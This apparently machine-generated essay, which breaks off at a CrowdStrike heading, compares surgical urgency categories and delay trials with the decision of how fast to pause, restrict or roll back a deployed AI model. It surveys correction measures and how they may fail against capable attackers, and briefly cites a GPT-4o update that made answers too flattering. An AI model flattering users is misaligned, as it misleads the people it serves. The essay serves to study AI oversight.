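# Surgical urgency categories as a model for when to pause or change a deployed AI system

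## The surgical urgency categories and the AI systems they might apply to

When a developer finds a fault in an AI model that people are already using, it has to decide how long the fault can wait. It could cut off access within minutes, leave the model running for a few days while engineers work on a fix, or include the fix in the next planned release. Hospitals face this kind of decision many times a day, and surgeons make it by sorting operations into established urgency categories, based on how long each patient can safely wait. An AI developer might be able to sort faults in the same way.

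Everyday medical language has three of these bands. An emergency operation has to start at once, because the patient may otherwise die or lose a limb or an organ. An urgent operation can wait for hours or days, often long enough for doctors to stabilise the patient first, but not for an ordinary slot on the schedule. For an elective operation, the patient and the hospital choose a date in advance. Elective surgery can still be necessary. For example, removing a bowel tumour that is not yet blocking the bowel is elective, but the patient may well die of the tumour without the operation.

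### The NCEPOD classification

The United Kingdom has a more exact version. The National Confidential Enquiry into Patient Outcome and Death, or NCEPOD, which reviews the quality of hospital care, brought in four categories in December 2004:

- **Immediate** interventions save a life, a limb or an organ, and resuscitation goes on at the same time as the surgery. The patient should normally reach the operating theatre within minutes of the decision to operate, and staff will break into another list if they have to. A ruptured aortic aneurysm, in which the body's main artery has burst, belongs here.
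- **Urgent** interventions deal with conditions that have come on or worsened suddenly and may threaten life, limb or organ. Many fractures count too, and so does the relief of severe symptoms. The target is hours, at night if necessary.
- **Expedited** patients are stable and need early treatment for something that is no immediate threat, such as a tendon injury. They should have it within days, and not at night.
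- **Elective** covers everything else, at a time to suit patient, hospital and staff.

NCEPOD's *Appendix A. Glossary* gives times for the four older categories: emergency surgery usually within one hour, urgent surgery within 24 hours, scheduled surgery usually within three weeks, and elective surgery at a time that suited both patient and surgeon.

Ian Martin, then NCEPOD's coordinator for surgery, explained in *Who Operates When?* (Martin, 2004) why the old categories needed replacing. Hospitals were applying them inconsistently. In a sample of about 72,000 cases, three eight-year-olds with apparently similar forearm fractures were classed differently, one as emergency, one as urgent and one as scheduled. The categories also had a gap. A twisted testicle does not threaten life, so it did not meet the definition of an emergency, yet it needs surgery sooner than the 24 hours that "urgent"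 allowed. The old top category conflated how bad the harm would be with how soon it would occur. The 2004 wording closes the gap by including threats to limbs and organs as well as to life.

The three everyday tiers fit over NCEPOD's four if the middle tier takes in both "urgent" and "expedited".

| Everyday tier | NCEPOD category since December 2004 | Target time after the decision to operate | Nearest older category |
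|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | Immediate | Minutes | Emergency (about one hour) |
| Urgent | Urgent | Hours | Urgent (24 hours) |
| Urgent | Expedited | Days | Scheduled (three weeks) |
| Elective | Elective | Planned in advance | Elective (planned) |

From here on, "emergency" has this narrow sense, which NCEPOD calls "immediate". Many doctors use the word more loosely. The Royal College of Anaesthetists' *Guidelines for the Provision of Emergency Anaesthesia Services 2025* (2023) uses it for both "immediate" and "urgent" procedures. The *Clinical guide to surgical prioritisation during the coronavirus pandemic* (2020) counts an operation as an emergency if the patient needs it within 24 hours, and as urgent if the patient needs it within 72 hours. Stanford's guidelines, as quoted in *Impact of the COVID-19 Pandemic on the Practice of Hand and Upper Extremity Surgeons*, count surgery as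 urgent if the patient needs it within 30 days.

Some hospitals divide the middle tier further. *Simulation-based evaluation of operating room management policies* describes one whose single "urgent" category included both patients who needed surgery within 6 hours and patients who needed it within 24, so staff were running two policies under one name. The British audit of emergency laparotomies (operations that open the abdomen) assigns its own hours to the NCEPOD categories: under 2 for immediate, 2 to 6 and 6 to 18 for two grades of urgent, and over 18 for expedited. The Royal College of Anaesthetists reports median waits of 1.5, 2.8, 6.2 and 21.4 hours for the four groups. More urgent patients therefore do have shorter waits in practice, although 1.5 hours is longer than "within minutes" suggests. An AI developer that borrowed the tiers would also have to set its own time limits.

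NCEPOD intended the categories for four uses. Managers need each patient's category to build the day's operating lists. Afterwards, a hospital can check whether patients reached theatre in a time that suited their condition, and whether staff worked at night only when they had to. Over a longer period, it can see which kinds of patient fill which kinds of session and plan accordingly.

Three of these uses are checks after the fact, and they work only if the record is accurate. NCEPOD therefore insists that a patient's urgency and the type of list on which the operation takes place are separate facts. An urgent patient who ends up on a routine list is still urgent, and changing the entry to "elective" to match the list removes the evidence that the patient was on the wrong one. Software developers could easily make the same mistake. A developer that fixes a dangerous fault in its next scheduled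 release may have treated an urgent fault late, so the timing of the fix does not show that the fault was elective.

### One operation in four categories

NCEPOD uses hemicolectomy, the removal of roughly half of the large bowel, to show why operations can't be sorted into fixed lists of emergency and elective procedures. The surgeon may remove much the same length of bowel each time, but the urgency depends on why the patient needs the operation. It is immediate if the patient is bleeding into the gut and may die of it, urgent if the bowel has perforated, expedited if a blockage is developing, and elective if there is a cancer that is not causing a blockage.

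Other procedures also fall into more than one category. Removing a spleen is immediate for life-threatening bleeding after an injury, urgent if an injured spleen keeps bleeding, and elective for a blood disease. NCEPOD lists coronary angioplasty, which opens a narrowed heart artery, as a typical procedure in all four categories.

The urgency category therefore depends on the patient's condition, not on the procedure. Applied to AI, this rules out a policy that always treats withdrawing a model as an emergency measure and retraining one as routine. A rollback, which replaces the current version of a model with an earlier one, might be the right response to a model that is giving users dangerous instructions or to one whose manner they find tiresome. The engineers do the same work in both cases, but only the first requires them to do it the same day.

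### Deployed models and who can change them

An AI model is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs such as text, predictions or images. Its behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers adjusted during training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines deployment as putting an AI system into operational use, where real users can access it, so a deployed model is one that people outside the development team are using.

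Most people use such a model through an app or a website. Businesses more often use it through an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests to the model and receive its answers. A hospital's note-taking tool or a bank's help desk may run on someone else's model this way, without the user knowing whose it is.

With either route, the weights stay on computers controlled by the developer or by a cloud company hosting the model for it. Users send requests to those computers and get answers back. Thousands of copies may be running, but one organisation is in charge of them all. If it swaps in a new version, every user's next request goes to that version, and nobody has to install anything. This is why, as Bengio and colleagues note, the host of a closed model can roll out a fix to everyone.

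Central control also lets the developer intervene without switching everything off. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sorts the available measures into restrictions on particular users, limits on how often people can use the model, restrictions on its capabilities or features, bans on certain uses, and shutdown. A developer can combine them. For example, it might pause the model (withdraw access for some or all users, with the option of restoring it) but keep it running for an emergency service that has no fallback, meaning no other system or person to take over. It might also add a classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests or outputs and blocks those it classifies as dangerous.

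Measures like these are mostly containment, which stops or slows the harm without removing its cause. Repair removes the cause, for instance by retraining, and usually takes longer. Surgeons make the same distinction, and a patient may need containment more urgently than repair. When a tumour blocks the bowel, surgeons can sometimes hold the passage open with a stent, a small tube, and remove the tumour weeks later in a planned operation.

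None of this works for an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download. The developer can stop offering the file, and hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take it down, which puts off casual users, but copies on other people's machines keep working. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls such releases one-directional because a company can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. A corrected version helps only those who choose to install it. The developer also can no longer see how people use the model, so it may not learn of a fault. Other companies may also have built the faulty version into their own products.

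The developer of an open-weight model can still judge that a fault is an emergency, but it can do little beyond pausing any service it runs itself, publishing a fix and warning people. Tse and colleagues conclude that such a developer needs a wider margin of safety before release, with warning thresholds in testing set at a lower level of capability. O'Brien and colleagues exclude these models from their scheme, arguing that nobody could enforce the restrictions. The surgical comparison likewise can guide a developer only as far as the developer still controls access.

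### The argument for borrowing the categories

For models under central control, the argument runs as follows.

1. Delay does harm, and people can estimate how much.
2. Haste does harm too.
3. People can sort cases in advance by the balance between the harm of delay and the harm of haste.
4. Faults in deployed AI models resemble surgical cases in these respects.

Therefore a developer can decide how fast to act on a fault by placing it in an urgency category.

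Few people dispute the first premise in surgery. The Royal College of Anaesthetists bases access to operating theatres on the principle that no patient should get worse while waiting, and it warns that emergency patients are at risk of this.

The harm of haste is harder to isolate, because the patients whom surgeons rush are also the sickest. The largest recent comparison is by Kamarajah, Adisa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating quality of colorectal cancer surgery across elective and emergency health systems*. They studied 13,101 patients in 95 countries who had surgery meant to cure bowel cancer, and counted an operation as an emergency if it began within 48 hours of the decision to operate. Surgeons left tumour at the edge of the cut or within a millimetre of it in 13.7% of emergency operations and 4.5% of elective ones. After the researchers adjusted for cancer stage, age, general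 fitness, the site of the tumour and the type of surgery, the odds were still about two and a half times as high in emergencies, so the usual explanation, that emergency patients have more advanced cancer, does not account for the whole gap. But they did not list a blocked or perforated bowel among their adjustments, and either would make the operation harder at any speed, so the disease probably still explains some of the difference.

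*Process and outcome differences in the care of patients* (Banks, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) shows in more detail what a rushed team leaves out. The study followed 806 patients in the north of England who had surgery for cancer of the right side of the colon, most of them by hemicolectomy. Within 30 days, 9.7% of the emergency patients had died, compared with 1.0% of the elective patients. This difference can't be attributed to haste alone, because about a third of the emergency patients had cancer at the most advanced stage, compared with fewer than a tenth of the elective patients. But the typical emergency patient had surgery one day after arriving, while the typical elective patient waited 45 days, and the shorter wait affected their care. Only 20% of the emergency patients had a colonoscopy before surgery, compared with 95% of the elective patients. About 7% of the emergency patients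 had a surgeon who was not a bowel specialist, while none of the elective patients did. The skipped tests and less suitable surgeons plausibly did harm, though nobody can say how many of the deaths they account for.

Two decades of British practice support the third premise. NCEPOD asks the consultant who will operate to choose the category when the decision to operate is made. The three forearm fractures show that sorting can go wrong, but staff who sort imperfectly can still do better than if they treated everyone in order of arrival.

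The argument now depends mostly on the resemblance between AI faults and surgical cases, which has some support. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments: if they act too early, they may lock in measures that do not work, and if they wait for proof, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. The choice in surgery is similar, but this dilemma concerns policy made over years rather than a decision a company must make the same day. O'Brien and colleagues discuss a closer case, the shutdown of a deployed model. In 2023 they predicted, without measuring the effects, that a shutdown could break products other firms have built on the model and, in some industries, lead to deaths.

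The tiers can be useful even if the resemblance is imperfect. If only the times differ, a developer can keep the tiers and change the hours. It would be more serious if the harm of waiting could not be compared with the harm of rushing. A surgeon weighs both harms for a single patient, but a fault in a model can affect many users at once, and a pause may hurt people the fault would never have affected. The surgeon can also examine the patient again in an hour to see whether the patient has got worse. A developer has to estimate the harm of waiting another hour from usage logs and complaints, and some of the people harmed will never complain.

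## Urgency, severity and the cost of waiting

The harm a patient would suffer by waiting another hour is different from the total harm they face, though a frightening diagnosis makes the two seem the same. Australian emergency departments train their nurses to distinguish them. The Department of Health and Aged Care's *Emergency Triage Education Kit* (2024) defines urgency as how quickly staff need to see a patient to prevent deterioration or further suffering, and severity as how badly the patient's organs or body systems are malfunctioning. A patient's condition can be severe without being very urgent.

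In the comparison with AI, urgency is how much harm each further hour of delay adds, and severity is how bad the harm would be, regardless of when it happens.

### A slow cancer and a twisted testicle

Bowel cancer that causes no blockage, which NCEPOD classes as elective, is very severe, but waiting one more day for surgery makes little difference. Waiting several weeks may do harm, since the tumour can grow or spread in that time.

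Much less is at stake with a twisted testicle, which fell between NCEPOD's old categories, but the damage comes fast because the cord that carries its blood supply is twisted. *A Systematic Review of Testicle Survival Time After a Torsion Event* (2019) pooled 30 articles covering more than 2,100 patients. The articles gave results in six-hour steps for 1,283 of these patients, and *A Pair of Testicular Torsion Medicolegal Cases with Caveats* lists those results as follows.

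| Hours since the testicle twisted | Testicles that survived |
|---|---|
| 0–6 | 97.2% |
| 7–12 | 79.3% |
| 13–18 | 61.3% |
| 19–24 | 42.5% |
| 25–48 | 24.4% |
| More than 48 | 7.4% |

Over the first day, survival falls by about 18 percentage points every six hours, or roughly 3 points an hour. The survival rates in the later rows also understate the harm, because a testicle can survive and still shrink. JournalFeed's *Testicular Torsion Salvage at 24 Hours?*, a summary of the review for emergency doctors, reports that more than a third shrank when the twist had lasted over 18 hours.

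Emergency departments in Australia and New Zealand take the speed of the loss into account when they sort arriving patients on a five-step scale published by the Australasian College for Emergency Medicine (ACEM). ACEM's *Guidelines on the Implementation of the Australasian Triage Scale in Emergency Departments* (2023) put suspected torsion in the second category, alongside acute stroke, where assessment and treatment should start within 10 minutes. A condition that doesn't threaten life can qualify for that category if treatment in the first few minutes could change the outcome. By contrast, "significant complexity or severity" is one of the grounds for the fourth category, where patients may wait an hour.

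Severity and urgency can also differ for faults in AI systems. Suppose a company learns that a feature it plans to switch on next month would give dangerous advice about drug doses. The fault is severe, but engineers lose nothing by taking a week to fix it. Now suppose a booking assistant will start sending patients to the wrong clinic tomorrow morning. Few of them will be seriously harmed, but somebody has to deal with the fault tonight. A severity scale for AI incidents would rightly rank the first fault higher, but that ranking does not determine which one to work on first.

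### The expected loss from acting at a given time

Knowing how fast harm is building up is only half of the decision. The surgeon also needs to know what the patient would gain from the wait. The two can go into one sum:

L(t) = H(t) + R(t)

Here t is the number of hours between the decision and the operation. H(t) is the harm that accumulates while the patient waits until t, R(t) is the risk of the operation itself if it starts at t, and L(t) is the total expected loss. H and R have to be in the same unit, such as percentage points of risk of death. H rises with time. R usually falls at first, because staff can use the time to replace lost fluid, get test results or bring in a more suitable surgeon.

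Waiting another hour is worthwhile only if R falls by more in that hour than H rises. The best time to operate is when the two rates are equal, or immediately if H is already rising faster than R is falling. Urgency is the rate at which H rises. The expected harm of the next hour is the extra chance of a bad outcome in that hour multiplied by its severity, so a terrible outcome can have low urgency if its probability hardly changes from one hour to the next.

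An invented example shows how the best time to operate depends on the harm done by each hour of waiting. An operation carries a 10% risk of death if the surgeon starts now, 6% after six hours of preparation and 5% after 24 hours. The table gives the total loss for three patients who need this operation and differ only in how much risk each hour of waiting adds.

| Risk added by each hour of waiting | Operate now | Operate after 6 hours | Operate after 24 hours |
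|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | **10** | 12 + 6 = 18 | 48 + 5 = 53 |
| 0.5 points | 10 | **3 + 6 = 9** | 12 + 5 = 17 |
| 0.01 points | 10 | 0.06 + 6 = 6.06 | **0.24 + 5 = 5.24** |

The first patient should go to theatre at once and the second in six hours. The third does best by waiting a day, and after that the hospital can be flexible about the date. If the operation's risk stays at 5%, waiting a week gives a total of 6.68, still well below 10. The same operation therefore falls into the emergency, urgent or elective tier depending on the patient, as NCEPOD's hemicolectomy did.

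The boundaries between the tiers follow from the same numbers. Six hours of preparation lowers the risk by 4 points, so it is worthwhile only if waiting adds less than 4/6, or about 0.67, points an hour. The next 18 hours lower the risk by just 1 more point, so they are worthwhile only if waiting adds less than about 0.06 points an hour. Anyone who disputes a time limit should be able to say whether they disagree with the figure for how fast the harm builds up or the one for how much the preparation helps.

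Often the surgeon can't be sure of the hourly harm. For example, the patient might be losing either 2 points an hour or 0.5. Because the total loss is proportional to the hourly harm, the surgeon can use the average of the two, weighted by their probabilities. That average exceeds 0.67 if the chance of the faster loss is above one in nine. So even a fairly unlikely emergency can justify acting at once, which supports ACEM's practice of applying the 10-minute limit when torsion is only suspected. The surgeon may also be able to look again in half an hour, but a patient losing 2 points an hour would lose a point in that time.

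Containment changes the calculation by slowing H. If a quick measure cut the first patient's hourly harm from 2 points to 0.5, surgery could wait six hours and the total would still drop from 10 to 9, provided the measure carried almost no risk. Doctors can sometimes do this for torsion by untwisting the testicle by hand from the outside. *Testicular torsion with preserved flow* cites a study of 133 patients in which 97% kept the testicle when this worked, compared with 75% when it failed or wasn't tried. Looser twists are probably easier to undo and less damaging anyway, so untwisting may not explain the whole difference.

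The formula simplifies real cases by treating the harm of waiting and the risk of operating as separate, when a patient who gets worse also becomes riskier to operate on. It also counts only one person's losses, whereas the harm from a fault in a deployed model accumulates across everyone who uses it. And it counts harm only from the moment of the decision, so past harm affects urgency only as evidence of how fast more is coming.

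Researchers have directly measured the harm from each week of waiting in a few settings. *The occurrence of adverse events in relation to time after registration* followed people who joined a waiting list for heart bypass surgery between 1992 and 2005. In the middle, or semiurgent, group, 0.5 patients died for every 1,000 weeks that patients spent waiting, a risk of death of about 0.05% a week or 0.2% a month. The nonurgent group had nearly the same death rate, at 0.6, and the urgent group's rate of 0.9 is based on only four deaths. The groups differed more in how often patients suddenly needed unplanned emergency surgery: 10.3 times per 1,000 weeks in the urgent group, 2.1 in the semiurgent and 1.2 in the nonurgent. The doctors had sorted patients well by their risk of suddenly getting worse, though this was barely visible in the death rates.

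### Two trials of faster surgery

The clearest way to learn how much waiting harms patients is to randomly assign them to different waits, so that the groups should be alike in everything else. Surgeons have done this for hip fractures and appendicitis.

Most people with a broken hip are old, and they lie in bed in pain until they have surgery. In *Accelerated surgery versus standard care in hip fracture (HIP ATTACK)*, Borges, Bhandari and colleagues randomly assigned 2,970 patients at 69 hospitals in 17 countries either to the usual wait or to surgery as soon as possible, with a goal of six hours from diagnosis. The median wait was 24 hours in the standard group and 6 hours in the accelerated group. Within 90 days, 10% of the standard group and 9% of the accelerated group had died, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Major complications affected 22% of each group.

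Faster surgery did help in smaller ways. Delirium affected 9% of the accelerated patients and 12% of the others. The accelerated patients also had fewer urinary infections, began moving roughly 21 hours sooner and went home a day earlier on average. The benefit looked much larger for patients whose blood tests already suggested heart damage, of whom 10% died after accelerated surgery and 24% after standard care. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so the result needs another trial before anyone relies on it. If it is right, patients with hip fractures do not all belong in the same urgency category.

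The trial compared L(6) with L(24). It could not measure H and R separately, so the harm of waiting and the benefit of preparation might both have been large and cancelled out. That seems unlikely, because the accelerated patients had the same medical checks as everyone else, with a doctor on hand to do them quickly. The median accelerated patient was ready two hours after diagnosis. The median patient in the standard group was ready after four hours and had surgery after 24. Most of that wait was spent queueing for an operating theatre, which does not reduce R, just as time in a release queue does not add to the testing of a software fix.

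*Role of preoperative in-hospital delay on appendiceal perforation while awaiting appendicectomy (PERFECT)* (2023) tested whether a longer wait for surgery makes the appendix more likely to burst. Guidelines at the time ranged from surgery without delay to surgery within 24 hours. Researchers at two Finnish hospitals and one Norwegian hospital randomly assigned 1,822 adults with appendicitis to surgery within 8 hours or within 24. Surgeons found a perforated appendix in 8% of the first group and 9% of the second, a difference of 0.6 percentage points before rounding. The data were compatible with anything from 2.1 points fewer perforations in the 24-hour group to 3.2 points more, and the researchers had decided beforehand to accept an increase of up to 5 points. Complications were about equally common in both groups, and nobody died.

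Those limits overstate how long the patients waited. Mohindra and McLeod (2023) point out in *Appendicitis, "Surgery to see in the morning"*, a commentary on the trial, that the median waits were 6 and 14 hours, and that 24% of the slower group had surgery within 8 hours. Without those patients, the difference grows to 3.1 points, and the range of plausible values reaches 6.4, past the margin of 5. Some patients in both groups were also taking antibiotics while they waited, for a second experiment, and the drugs may have slowed the disease. So the trial is good evidence that an overnight wait is safe for most of these patients, but weaker evidence about a full 24 hours.

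It also applies only to patients whom doctors had judged fit to wait, since the trial excluded anyone with signs that the appendix had burst. Some of the patients included may still have been at higher risk. Replying to critics in *Preoperative delay in uncomplicated appendicitis*, Jalava, Sallinen and Mentula (2024) write that a slightly longer wait seemed to matter less than an appendicolith, a hard lump lodged in the appendix. They warn that the trial was too small to settle this, and they advise doctors to assess each patient.

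Another limitation is that the trial only started counting time in the hospital. *The impact of timing on outcomes in appendicectomy* pooled results for 933 patients and counted from the first symptoms instead. The appendix had perforated in 25.3% of those who had surgery within 24 hours, 29.9% of those who waited one to two days and 40.6% of those who waited longer. Patients who come in late may differ in other ways, but some of the damage probably happened at home, where a hospital time limit could not prevent it. Similarly, a fault in a model may harm people for weeks before the developer hears of it.

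### Why cohort studies find more harm

Researchers will not randomise patients with a ruptured aorta to delayed surgery, so the evidence for the most dangerous conditions comes from cohort studies, which compare patients who happened to wait with patients who did not.

McIsaac, Abdulla and colleagues (2017), in *Association of delay of urgent or emergency surgery with mortality*, studied 15,160 adults who had emergency operations at one hospital in Ottawa. Surgeons there put each patient in one of five urgency bands, with maximum waits of 45 minutes, 2 hours, 4 hours, 8 hours and 24 hours. Of the 2,820 patients who reached theatre late, 4.9% died in hospital, compared with 3.2% of those who were on time. The researchers then matched each late patient with an on-time patient who was similar in urgency, type of surgery and health. The gap stayed at about one extra death for every 60 late patients.

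These results look very different from those of the two trials, partly because patients don't wait at random and sometimes wait because they are ill. A patient with a weak heart may need treatment before an anaesthetic is safe, and is more likely to die whatever the timing. In a study that ignores the reason for the wait, deaths caused by the heart disease will appear to be caused by the delay, a problem statisticians call confounding.

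*Effects of Capacity-Related Delay to Hip Fracture Surgery on Mortality* (King, Wakefield and colleagues, 2026) used records of why patients at one British teaching hospital had waited more than 36 hours for surgery. Of those whom doctors had held back for medical reasons, 13% died within 30 days, compared with 4.5% of those who had waited only because the hospital lacked theatre capacity. A study that mixed the two groups would make waiting look far more dangerous than it was.

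King and colleagues excluded patients whose surgery was delayed for medical reasons and still found higher mortality among those who waited. In 955 matched pairs, 5.2% of the patients delayed by a lack of capacity died within 30 days, against 3.1% of those who had surgery within 36 hours. After a year the figures were 27% and 21%. Frail patients accounted for most of the early difference. Whether a theatre is full has little to do with how ill any one patient is, so this comparison is closer to a random one than those in most cohort studies, although it covers a single hospital and some confounding may remain. The same argument gives some support to the Ottawa figures. That hospital recorded a reason for only 39% of its delays, but 86% of those were caused by a shortage of staff or theatres, or by a more urgent case, rather than by the patient's own condition.

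Confounding can also make delay look safe. In the Ottawa cohort, the odds of death rose with the wait until it reached about 1.1 times the limit, then fell as the wait grew longer. This is probably because staff hurried the patients they were worried about, so those who waited longest were the ones who could tolerate the delay. McIsaac and colleagues had already excluded 115 patients who waited more than three times their limit, because anyone who survived such a wait might differ from the other patients.

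Some of the disagreement arises because the studies compared different waits. HIP ATTACK tested 6 hours against 24, and King and colleagues compared surgery before and after 36 hours. Both can be right if the harm from waiting barely grows during the first day and climbs during the second. Other hip studies mostly fit this pattern. *Hip fracture surgery within 24 hours* describes a hospital that kept strictly to a 24-hour limit, where patients who had surgery earlier within that day were no more likely to be alive a year later. It also cites a pooled analysis of more than 25,000 patients in which waiting over 48 hours was associated with nearly double the odds of death, while waiting over 24 hours made no clear difference. Another pooled analysis found fewer deaths with surgery inside 24 hours, so it is still uncertain exactly when the risk starts to climb.

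The trials and the Ottawa cohort also studied different patients. Doctors will randomise only when they don't know which wait is better, so trials tend to cover conditions where a few hours make little difference. The Ottawa cohort included ruptured aneurysms and bleeding inside the skull, which such a trial would not include. HIP ATTACK and PERFECT therefore don't show that surgical delay is generally harmless.

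The results of the Ottawa study and HIP ATTACK conflict less than their headline findings do. The Ottawa study found a gap of 1.7 percentage points in deaths, which is within the range HIP ATTACK could not rule out, from 1 point in favour of waiting to 3 points against it. *Accelerated Care of Patients with Hip Fractures is Associated with Lower Risk* pooled HIP ATTACK with its pilot and one other randomised trial, and found death rates of 10.3% with faster surgery and 10.9% without. Confirming a difference of 0.6 points would take a far larger trial.

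### Time limits set by intuition

Many hospital time limits began as somebody's judgement. ACEM bases the conditions listed in its five categories on research where it can and on expert consensus otherwise. Even in HIP ATTACK, the researchers chose the six-hour goal because it was much faster than normal care and a pilot had shown that hospitals could manage it.

The studies suggest that judgements about how long patients can wait may be too strict or too lax. For uncomplicated appendicitis, the stricter limits were tighter than most patients needed. *Safety of in-hospital delay of appendectomy in complicated appendicitis* reports that international guidelines from 2025 accept a wait of up to 24 hours, so hospitals can move many of these operations from the night to the following day. For hip fractures, a hospital with no firm limit may be letting frail patients wait past the point where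 delay raises their risk of death.

The chance of saving a testicle after torsion falls steadily with time, with no sudden drop at eight hours. Doctors have long learned that a testicle survives for six to eight hours, and a doctor who treats this as a fixed deadline may relax in the second hour, when each hour of delay already lowers the chance by about 3 percentage points, or give up in the tenth, when most testicles can still be saved. Survival time also varies widely between patients. According to *Testicular torsion with preserved flow*, a testicle can die within four hours if the cord has made two full turns, but can last for several days if the twist is partial. A single time limit for all torsion patients has to be short enough for the worst case, so most patients will have more time than it implies.

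Even a good time limit can be missed. In a French study, *Association of Organizational Pathways With the Delay of Emergency Surgery*, 32.5% of emergency operations started late, and the most urgent cases were often among them. The study was too small to show whether the delays caused deaths.

There is much less evidence on AI faults. Nobody appears to have run a trial of how much harm delay causes when a deployed model goes wrong. Such a trial would be hard to run because serious model faults are rarer and more varied than hip fractures. A developer could give a fix to a random half of its users today and to the rest next week, then compare the harm in the two groups. But as in surgery, it could justify this only for faults it already believed could wait, so the experiment would not show how much harm delay causes in emergencies.

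Time limits for AI therefore have to be based on judgement and records of past incidents. These records have the same weakness as the hip-fracture cohorts. Developers presumably respond fastest to the faults that worry them most, so the incidents with the quickest responses may well be the ones that did the most harm. A careless reader could conclude that responding quickly increased the harm.

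## The harm done by pausing or changing a model at once

A surgeon who operates sooner usually accepts a higher R, the risk of the operation itself. A developer that pauses or changes a faulty model at once takes a similar risk. Pausing the model also cuts off people who were using it safely, some of whom may need it urgently. Changing it can break things that used to work. Both risks usually fall if the developer waits, because engineers can test the change and customers can arrange a fallback. The initial risk depends on which measure the developer chooses.

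### The five kinds of correction

O'Brien and colleagues proposed the five kinds of correction, from limits on particular users to shutdown, but gave no times for them. How fast each one is depends mostly on what the developer has to do.

Blocking a user is the quickest and narrowest measure. Disabling an account takes moments, stops that person's misuse and harms nobody else, unless the developer has blocked the wrong person. But it can be hard to know whom to block. O'Brien and colleagues note that paying customers are easier to identify than people who reach the model through another company's app, so a developer may have to choose between blocking the whole app and blocking nobody. The developer can also close the model to everyone except an approved list. This works against attackers it can't identify, but everyone else off the list loses access too, so it is really a pause with exceptions.

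A cap on how many requests a user can send, or how many answers the model gives in an hour, can also be imposed quickly if the software already supports one. It slows harm but doesn't stop it, so it helps when the harm depends on volume, as with mass-produced misinformation, but hardly at all when a single answer could be disastrous. The cap disrupts heavy users, who are often businesses. In one invented scenario in *Deployment corrections*, a company brings back an hourly cap after political operatives use its model to destabilise a small country. The company exempts emergency services and energy firms, and keeps the cap on everyone else for several months while it deals with the culprits.

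Limits on features vary the most in how fast they take effect. Engineers can almost immediately switch off a feature such as fine-tuning, which lets customers train the model further. They can apply an output filter quickly if it already exists, but building one takes longer. Removing a dangerous ability from the model itself is a repair that requires more training, and its success is uncertain. O'Brien and colleagues point out that training on human feedback steers a model away from dangerous outputs without removing the ability to produce them. Filters hurt people whose legitimate work resembles harmful use, and the new classifier on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model blocked harmless requests too.

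A developer can ban a use, such as medical advice, as fast as it can publish a new policy. Enforcing the ban takes longer because the developer has to find out who its customers are and what they do with the model. Until then, the ban mostly hurts customers who obey it. O'Brien and colleagues put such bans in the same group as cutting the model off from tools such as a web browser. Cutting off tools doesn't depend on anyone's obedience and can take effect immediately.

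Shutting down a hosted model stops everything it is doing, including harm nobody has diagnosed yet, but every user loses access. Microsoft withdrew Tay, a chatbot that had turned abusive, after 16 hours. Meta withdrew Galactica, a model that invented facts, after three days. Neither had been available long enough for many other products to depend on it. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will be less willing to withdraw models that have become part of other people's software.

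Much of the technology for these measures already exists. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated twenty ways to monitor, verify and control how people use deployed models, and found commercial technology in production for fifteen of them. The rating assumes a cooperative company and users of low to medium skill. A restriction may therefore inconvenience ordinary users immediately and still fail to stop the capable attacker who was the reason for it.

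### Containment before repair

Surgeons use damage-control surgery for patients who can neither wait for an operation nor survive a full one. *Damage control surgery* (Beuran and Iordache, 2008) traces the term to the navy, where it means getting initial control of a damaged ship. Surgeons used to try to repair every injury in one operation. But a patient who has lost a lot of blood becomes cold, and their blood turns acidic and stops clotting properly. Patients in that state often can't survive hours of surgery.

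Damage control splits the work into three stages. The surgeon first opens the abdomen, stops the bleeding and any leak from the bowel, and leaves the other repairs for later. The team then closes the abdomen temporarily and moves the patient to intensive care, typically for 24 to 48 hours, to correct the patient's temperature, acidity and clotting. The surgeon finishes the repair only after that.

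The first published series, by Stone and colleagues in 1983, had 31 patients. According to *Predictive factors of mortality in damage control surgery for abdominal trauma*, 35% died when surgeons packed the abdomen to stop the bleeding and postponed the rest of the operation, compared with 93% when they did the full repair at once. That gap is hard to dismiss even in so small a group, but the patients were not randomised, and *The European guideline on management of major bleeding and coagulopathy following trauma* acknowledges that the method became standard without randomised trials.

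Damage control surgery, which is done in stages, can also harm patients. Every patient in Stone's series who had staged surgery is reported to have had complications, though the source gives that figure for the series as a whole. *Evidence for use of damage control surgery and damage control interventions*, a systematic review, reports that survivors often suffer substantial lasting harm, so surgeons should use the method only when the patient's condition calls for it. The European guideline likewise recommends completing the repair in the first operation unless the patient is in deep shock, is still bleeding or shows one of the other listed danger signs.

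The short first operation slows the rise of H, the harm of waiting, and the time in intensive care lowers R for the long operation. A developer can likewise restrict the model or roll it back first, then retrain and test it while the restriction holds. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) records that OpenAI took the first step in April 2025, when it rolled back a GPT-4o update that had made the model's answers too flattering.

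Rollback only helps if the earlier version lacks the fault. When that is unclear, O'Brien and colleagues suggest withdrawing earlier versions too. Containment can also come too late. If a user has already obtained the design of a dangerous pathogen from a model and shared it, disabling the account won't retrieve the design, although tighter access may stop the next person. Repairing the model still matters, and the repair needs testing to check that it has removed the fault and hasn't caused a new one.

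Figures from a working AI service suggest how much slower repair can be. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) examined 156 serious incidents between April and June 2025 in a Microsoft system that runs language models for customers, and sorted them by the first action that worked.

| First effective action | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| None needed beyond monitoring | 48% |
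| Hotfix, an urgent change to code or settings | 28% |
| Adding computing capacity | 10% |
| Restarting machines or moving work between them | 9% |
| Sending traffic elsewhere | 4% |
| Deleting a deployment | 1% |

In April, a quarter of incidents were still not under control about 32 hours after they began, and in May the figure was 49 hours. Ranganathan and colleagues attribute the long times largely to hotfixes, which engineers have to validate first. They found rerouting and restarts faster, but they report the times by month and not by remedy, so the size of the difference is unknown.

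The incidents were mostly timeouts, crashes and overloads, and automatic monitoring caught 74% of them. A model that gives bad medical advice returns it as a normal answer with no error code, so this kind of fault would probably take longer to find. Forty-eight percent of the incidents passed without any intervention, and pausing the service for each of those would have caused needless outages.

### The CrowdStrike update

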